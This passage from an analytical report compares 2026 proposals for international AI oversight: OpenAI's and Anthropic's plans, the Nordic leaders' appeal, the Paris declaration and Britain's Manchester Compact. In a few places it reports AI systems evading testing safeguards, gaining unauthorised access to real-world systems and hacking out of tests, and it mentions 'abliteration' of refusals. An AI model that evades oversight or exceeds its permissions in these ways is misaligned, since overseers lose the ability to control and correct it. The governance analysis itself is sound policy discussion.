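Altman published his proposal in the Financial Times on the day Fable came back, adding that the forum would make AI "available to nations and companies that participate and follow the rules". Government representatives and independent experts would belong to it. Altman thought it could also govern the AI companies and protect them from commercial pressure to race unsafely. In a passage quoted by Reece (2026), he wrote that the most important questions should be settled by democratic processes, "not by a small number of companies in San Francisco".

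His models, according to SiliconANGLE, were aviation safety rules, international financial standards and the IAEA.

The offer resembles the bargain O'Keefe and Belfield proposed in 2024, with access to models in place of chips. Access to an online model is easier to withdraw, because a country that breaks the rules keeps the chips it has already bought. That makes the penalty quicker to apply, but it also makes members more dependent, as Europeans had just learned. The offer is less valuable to countries that can manage with an open Chinese model a few months behind.

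The forum would also share a weakness of those plans, since its members could hardly punish the United States by cutting it off from American models. The forum could govern OpenAI only if the US government enforced the forum's standards at home.

Two weeks later, Lehane (2026) recognized part of this problem in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. He called national legislation critical to an international framework and asked for federal testing, independent audits, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. OpenAI was therefore asking for more regulation than Altman had in 2024. Lehane also wanted American states to copy one another's laws, which would keep compliance simple for OpenAI.

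Enforcing the rules would require checking whether companies follow them. SiliconANGLE pointed out that inspectors can examine aircraft and nuclear plants, but outsiders see little of what happens inside a data center. The AI safety institutes could test finished models, but they would need more access to detect a secret training run.

### Whether China could take part

On May 13, hours before Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing, OpenAI's Lehane said the company would support a US-led global organization with China as a member. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) reports that he compared it to the IAEA and suggested building it by connecting the US testing center with AI safety institutes in other countries. Altman had said in India in February that the world might need something like the IAEA for AI, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact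 Summit 2026* (2026).

The table compares the plans from May to July.

| Plan | Members | What members would share | Place of China |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's global body, May | Countries around the world, led by the United States | Safety standards | Possible member |
| Amodei's coalition, June | Democracies first, then countries that meet its standards | Chips, safety rules, defense, economic benefits | No chips or chipmaking machines |
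| Macron's platform, June | A number of democracies | Standards, information on security threats | Outside |
| Altman's forum, June and July | Democratic countries, according to Lehane; in Altman's article, nations and companies that follow the rules | Standards, risk analysis, access to AI | Outside in Lehane's version |

Lehane's two descriptions differ on whether members have to be democracies. OpenAI may have adapted its idea to the occasion, since Trump was about to seek agreements with China in May and was meeting democratic allies in June. Altman's July 1 wording could fit either version, because an authoritarian government can also follow rules. If China could join, Altman's forum would be far more useful for preventing accidents. But the White House had said it would reject worldwide governance of AI, and a promise of access would be hard to extend to China when one stated purpose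 of the June order was to keep the models from Chinese intelligence.

Amodei's position was more consistent. He credited chip controls with much of the American lead in AI and wanted to tighten them. He hoped the entire world would eventually join his coalition, so China could in principle join too, but its government would first have to give up AI-powered repression. Until then, he would try to keep China behind in AI.

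The two companies also wanted China's participation at different stages. OpenAI's May plan would have brought China in to help build a safety system, while Amodei would build the system without China and use the coalition's strength to attract or contain it. China has little reason to accept standards under American leadership, as OpenAI's plan requires, or to change how it governs, as Amodei's eventually would. On the day of the lunch, Chinese foreign minister Wang Yi called for an AI cooperation organization open to all countries, according to Quartz. China launched its own organization the following month.

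### The nuclear comparison

In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, written for the Toda Peace Institute, Jordan Ryan (2026) welcomed Amodei's call for binding regulation but objected to the coalition. Ryan noted that Amodei compared AI to nuclear weapons but left out the institutions that nuclear weapons led to. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA's safeguards were for rivals as well as friends. Ryan thought the rules for AI should also cover everyone, because a biological weapon designed with AI would endanger people whether or not their government belonged to a coalition.

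Ryan argued that a closed group could not check what was happening in countries outside it, and that those countries would have little reason to respect rules they had not helped write. He thought this was especially unfair to developing countries, many of which have weak health systems and poor cyber defenses. He wanted a UN General Assembly process on verifying frontier AI that gave the most exposed countries a central role in setting standards. Under his proposal, a body broader than any single coalition would certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary.

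Amodei's essay supports several replies. He wanted the coalition to be open eventually to any country that met its standards. He also thought that AI matching "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in a year or two, which would leave little time for a universal agreement. Nuclear agreements took much longer. The IAEA opened 12 years after the bombing of Hiroshima, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect 13 years after that. For the moment he preferred to regulate AI like aircraft, but he expected stricter measures to be necessary if it became more like material for nuclear weapons.

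Ryan proposed starting early to address the problem of time. He acknowledged that verification is hard, and recalled that in 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention after about a decade of work. That example also shows how one powerful country can stop a universal plan.

Outside its own members, the coalition would mainly need to check what happens in China. Most leading developers are in the United States or China, so a coalition that included the United States could inspect many of them without outside help. But it would need Beijing's consent to inspect the Chinese ones, and withholding chips would make that consent less likely. Ryan's point about legitimacy applies to many more countries. Amodei described developing countries as recipients of AI's benefits but gave them no part in writing the first rules.

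### Enforceable standards and the companies' motives

Brookings wanted the G7 to accept the executives' offer of common standards, but only if governments and civil society groups helped set the standards and compliance was compulsory. It thought the companies mainly wanted to avoid different rules in different countries, and would be happy with technical standards that gave "the appearance of accountability".

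Brookings cited two examples from finance. The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to write standards against money laundering. The task force can blacklist countries that ignore its standards, which makes foreign banks reluctant to deal with them. After the 2008 crisis, the Basel Committee agreed on new capital requirements for banks, and national regulators enforced them. Neither body needed a world government, because access to the financial system is valuable and national authorities could punish banks. For AI, this means the United States would have to enforce the standards against its own companies.

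Amodei already wanted binding rules and government power to block a model, so his essay does not conflict with Brookings on enforcement. They differ more on scope, because Brookings also wants standards for fair competition, such as giving app developers access to models and computing power, while Amodei would limit the power to block models to his four dangers. He reported that when Anthropic set itself rigid safety requirements, minor ones could take up nearly all the effort while serious risks went unnoticed. That is a good reason to keep safety tests narrow, but it does not show that governments should leave competition alone.

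In *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), Yao Xu and Guo Borui of Fudan University in Shanghai questioned Amodei's motives. They argued that Anthropic was trying to reassure investors before a possible stock market listing. Compulsory testing would cost Anthropic little, because it already tests its models, but could burden start-ups, universities and open-source developers. They also thought Amodei was trying to repair relations with the Trump administration by adopting its security goals, and noted that he would ban fully autonomous weapons only within the United States.

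Anthropic does have a commercial interest in Amodei's proposals, but his essay answers parts of the criticism. His tests would apply only above a compute threshold, and most start-ups and universities train models far too small to reach a high one. How much the rule would protect Anthropic from competitors therefore depends on the threshold, which the essay does not specify. Amodei still held, as in *The Adolescence of Technology*, that countries like Ukraine may need autonomous weapons and that their use requires outside checks.

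Amodei is also unlikely to have written the essay to please the administration. He criticized treating AI as a trade policy tool to "diffuse our technology stack around the world", a goal close to that of the American AI Exports Program. He wanted tighter chip controls months after Trump had eased them, and new limits on government surveillance.

Yao and Guo were more convincing about the conflict between supporting American strategy and selling to the world. Anthropic needs foreign customers, but the coalition Amodei asked for at Évian would be led by the government that had just cut those customers off. Unless the other members gained some say over American export orders, Anthropic and its foreign customers would have no more protection than they had on June 12.

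## Governments' calls for joint oversight, September to December 2026

The G7 summit in Évian ended in June 2026 without a promise of access to American models or an agreement on how to oversee them. That autumn, other governments began organizing their own efforts without waiting for the United States. Norway and Finland recruited leaders to call for an international institution, France persuaded governments and AI companies to sign a declaration, and Britain announced a plan for its year as chair of the G20. All three efforts concerned the dangers of the models and had little to do with chips or supply chains.

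### The call from Norway and Finland

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, published their appeal on September 21, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly. By then, 22 leaders from 20 countries had joined, according to *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They included the heads of government of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain and Singapore, the presidents of Kenya and South Africa, and Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the total at 21 countries and the Commission.

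The leaders wrote that capable AI systems had recently evaded testing safeguards and gained access to real-world systems without permission. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) contains their three requests:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety procedures, including mandatory testing before release, and give qualified outside evaluators enough access to judge the risks.
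- Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can get expertise and trustworthy evaluations.
- UN member states should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

The leaders addressed the first request to companies and did not say who would make the tests mandatory. Companies could drop tests that they had imposed on themselves. Few of the signatories could require the tests, because the leading developers are in the United States and China. The EU, which includes eight of the 20 countries, comes closest through its AI Act.

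The third request is based on what a model can do, whereas most earlier plans were based on the compute used to train it. This makes it less of a problem if training comes to require less compute. But the safety institutes' first joint test had shown how much scores depend on the testing method, so states would need to agree on the tests before they could agree that a model had crossed a threshold. They would also need access to models that companies use internally, or they might meet months too late.

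None of the three tasks would let the institution block an AI model. It could resemble the Financial Stability Board, which Carney used as a template in June, and leave enforcement to national regulators. But "enable verification" could also mean a body closer to the IAEA, with inspectors who visit data centers. The leaders did not specify which they meant, and that probably made the text easier to sign.

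The calls did not require participating governments to be democratic. Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, both monarchies, signed the appeal at its launch, as did Kazakhstan, which had joined both Pax Silica and China's AI organization that summer. Of the eight countries on all three membership lists from the 5G years, only Australia, Canada and Germany signed then. The appeal is closer to the UN process that Ryan wanted than to Amodei's coalition, and China could join the proposed institution without changing its system of government.

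But China, the United States, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed the text, as Stanciuc pointed out. It remained open to other leaders. Norway plans to continue the work in a smaller group, and will make frontier AI safety its main focus when it chairs Nordic and Baltic cooperation on digital policy in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). Ministers from the region also adopted a statement about relying too heavily on a few digital service providers. These governments see the danger of the models and dependence on the companies that sell them as related problems.

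### OpenAI's call for American leadership

On the day of the Nordic appeal, OpenAI called on the United States to lead an international coalition to coordinate AI standards, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*.

Twelve days earlier, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's Lehane (2026) had asked Congress for mandatory safety rules only for the handful of companies building the most capable systems. He argued that the United States needed credible standards at home to lead abroad. Other countries would then adopt compatible ways of measuring what models can do, managing the risks, and deciding when development should slow or stop. Until Congress acted, OpenAI would support state laws and work with other companies on voluntary standards.

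OpenAI and the Nordic group both supported independent testing and incident reports, and both wanted governments to agree in advance on signs that AI was becoming too dangerous. They disagreed about whether a UN institution or a US-led coalition should be in charge. The UN institution would belong to all its members, while the coalition would depend on the US government, which had cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models in June.

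Still, OpenAI's plan has an advantage over the Nordic one, because Congress can pass laws that bind OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the Norwegian and Finnish parliaments cannot. But the plan depends on Congress passing those laws, and in September Lehane was urging it to act before it adjourned. He did not say which countries could take part in the international standards or whether they would have to be democracies.

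### One Paris text with two names

On November 9, President Macron brought together about 50 leaders, company executives and researchers, many of them by video. The meeting produced a text that the Élysée published as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch government published as the Paris Declaration. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) uses both names. The lists of signatories differ.

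| Published by | States | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, November 9 | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI, Synthesia |
| Netherlands, November 10 | The same six, plus Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone | The same, without Sakana AI |

The "six countries and ten companies" in early news reports are those on the Canadian list. The Canadian government noted that the text was open to new endorsements, so Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone probably signed slightly later. The French and Dutch versions are nearly identical in wording to the Canadian one, except that they also include "verification" among the urgent priorities.

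Five of the first six states had also signed the Nordic appeal in September. But 15 of the 20 countries that had joined the appeal at its launch, including Germany, Australia and Singapore, are on neither Paris list. France, Britain and Japan, which had not joined the appeal in September, joined the declaration. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting, although the United States did not sign. China, Google and Meta did not sign either.

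The list of companies is long, but only OpenAI and Anthropic compete to build the most capable general-purpose model. Google, their main American rival, is missing. Among the others, Synthesia makes videos with AI presenters, Black Forest Labs is best known for image generators, and Hugging Face runs a website where developers share models.

### What the signers promised in Paris

The table shows the most specific promises and how the signers qualified them.

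| Subject | Promise | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Developers will support evaluation of their models by qualified independent evaluators | "Where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and consistent with existing practices |
| Shutdown | Developers will build ways to shut a model down, including during training and internal use | Only for operations within their control |
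| Test results | The signers will publish findings in a standard format and create a public repository | Only findings that are not sensitive |
| Incident alerts | The signers see value in common categories and in sharing information quickly | They will explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help |
| Whistleblowers | Governments will offer confidential channels for people to report concerns without retaliation | Only for concerns about systemic risks, on reasonable grounds |

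The qualifications on outside testing let each developer decide when a test is appropriate, and a company can keep its promise by continuing its existing practices. As a group, the signers made a stronger promise of strict compliance with "rigorous safety standards established or recognized by competent national authorities", with independent evaluation. The practical force of that promise depends on the country. The EU has a law to comply with, but in the United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are based, the federal testing center still relies on voluntary agreements.

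The passage on incident alerts is weaker than what OpenAI had asked for two months earlier. Lehane wanted the law to require prompt written notice to any organization whose security a model had circumvented without permission, if the model had then accessed, altered or destroyed its protected systems or data. The Paris signers called rapid alert systems essential but set no deadline for alerts and did not say who must receive them.

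The shutdown promise is more valuable, because it covers the period before release. A model that hacks its way out of a test does its damage before any customer has used it. But a company cannot switch off a copy that somebody else has downloaded, and Mistral and Black Forest Labs both publish model weights. The signers acknowledged the risk of "abliteration", a way of editing a model's weights so that it stops refusing dangerous requests, but made no specific promise about it.

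CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the Paris text was too weak, according to Stanciuc. A comparison with the 2024 Seoul summit supports the criticism. Companies at Seoul at least promised to set and publish their own risk limits. The Paris signers cited those commitments as groundwork but added no deadlines, penalties or common risk limits. Google and Meta signed at Seoul but not in Paris, so the Paris text also covers fewer of the leading companies.

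The plan for publishing test results could still be useful. The signers agreed in principle to a standard format, a question the network of safety institutes had left open in February. A country such as Sierra Leone, which cannot afford to test frontier models itself, could use results from the repository if developers and institutes contribute enough of them.

The declaration does little about the complaint that allied governments had taken to Évian. It does not promise access to American models or mention chips. It mentions the Nordic appeal but does not repeat its proposal for an institution. It does not mention democracy either, although in June Macron had announced a platform on much the same subjects for "several democracies". Bahrain was among the first six signatories, and no condition would prevent China from signing.

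### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the G20 presidency in December 2026 and will host the group's leaders in Manchester in November 2027. In September 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he would use the presidency to seek a global AI agreement, and presented Britain as an honest broker, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026).

He gave the plan a name and some content on November 30, soon after a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions that he suspected AI tools had made possible. Britain's AI Security Institute had also written to him about the growing risks. Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists the four subjects of the "Manchester Compact":

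1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly to governments and the public.
3. Independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks.
4. AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The second and third subjects cover much the same ground as the Paris declaration. The first is different because nobody yet has a reliable way to ensure that a very capable AI does what people want. Governments can agree to fund research on the problem, or to stop development at some point until researchers have solved it, but signing a compact will not solve it. Burnham did not say which of these agreements he had in mind. A British cybersecurity bill shows what stricter rules on the second subject could look like. It would require providers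 of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours and impose tougher fines on those that neglect security.

The AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in December. Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries. Few of them have a comparable institute, so the offer gives them a practical reason to cooperate. Britain gives up much less by sharing expertise than it would by sharing chips or models.

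Burnham's precedent is Gordon Brown, the last British prime minister to chair the G20, who rallied its members behind stricter financial regulation after the 2008 crisis, as Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026) relays from Politico. The Financial Stability Board dates from that effort, so Burnham and Carney are drawing on the same episode. Conditions were better for Brown because banks had already failed, the losses were plain, and Washington also wanted new rules. Burnham, according to Politico, faces American reservations, Chinese ambitions and disagreements within his own government.

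Britain will seek an international agreement before it introduces its own AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger domestic oversight, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Lehane recommended the opposite order to the United States. Britain's approach is defensible because a British law would have limited influence on how companies train models in California. But Google DeepMind, a leading developer whose parent company did not sign in Paris, has its headquarters in London, so Parliament could regulate at least part of its work. A country with such a law would also have an example to show the other G20 members.

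The schedule is another difficulty, because an agreement in November 2027 could come too late if AI really is close to improving itself without human direction. Barker (2026) suggests in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* that the timeline could shift dramatically, judging by Burnham's first four months in office.

### Membership and enforcement

Burnham said AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public", but he chose as the forum the G20, whose members include China, Russia and Saudi Arabia. Britain put including the main AI powers ahead of agreeing on political values, as it had at Bletchley in 2023.

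| Plan | Must members be democracies? | Could China join? | Who could enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordic appeal | No | Yes, as a UN member | National governments and the EU |
| OpenAI's coalition | Not specified | Not specified | The US government, over American companies |
| Paris declaration | No | Yes, if it endorsed the text | National authorities that have set standards |
| Manchester Compact | No | Yes, as a G20 member | National governments |

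The governments did not need to limit membership to democracies because they were not planning to share anything a rival could use against them. A country that joins an incident-reporting system or adopts a safety test gains little it could misuse, and its participation makes the other members safer. Amodei's coalition, by contrast, would pool chips and military defenses, so it has to be careful about whom it admits.

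The same feature makes the plans hard to enforce. The autumn texts contain no reward or penalty comparable to the chips in O'Keefe's and Belfield's plans or the access to AI in Altman's. The governments have some leverage, including Dutch chipmaking machines and the EU's market, but they did not tie it to the safety commitments. Using that leverage would have meant confronting the United States, and many signatories depend on American models, chips or military protection.

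### The American position

Three weeks before the Nordic appeal, a White House official said the United States would press G20 members not to create new bodies to oversee AI (Stan 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). The administration wanted other countries to follow its lead on AI policy but was itself divided over strategy (Curi 2026, *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop*).

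President Trump sounded somewhat more open to safety rules in November. Early in the month he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but also said "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

These statements do not rule out voluntary standards like those in the Paris declaration, which would have required little of the US government. The administration also accepts some forms of government control over AI, as its June order to Anthropic showed. It seems to object mainly to sharing that control with other countries. This is a serious obstacle for the Manchester Compact, because the G20 works by consensus and most of the leading developers are American.

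The administration was more willing to deal with China directly. In mid-September, the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that fear of catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for the two presidents' next meeting. A week later, Ruberry described tentative American outreach to Beijing, including a possible "deconfliction" hotline. Officials could use it to warn the other side about an accident or ask whether an attack was deliberate. If an AI agent in one country broke into a power grid in the other without orders, a quick call might prevent retaliation. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a similar line in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis.

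A hotline is easier to agree on than an inspection system, because neither side has to reveal how its models work or accept the other's standards. It would also connect the United States and China, which have most of the leading developers and did not sign the Paris declaration. But it would leave out other countries, so if a model escaped its developer's control in California, the US government might warn China before Canada or Norway. The signatures of OpenAI and Anthropic in Paris could help those other governments, because the companies can alert them directly even if the US government has not promised to.
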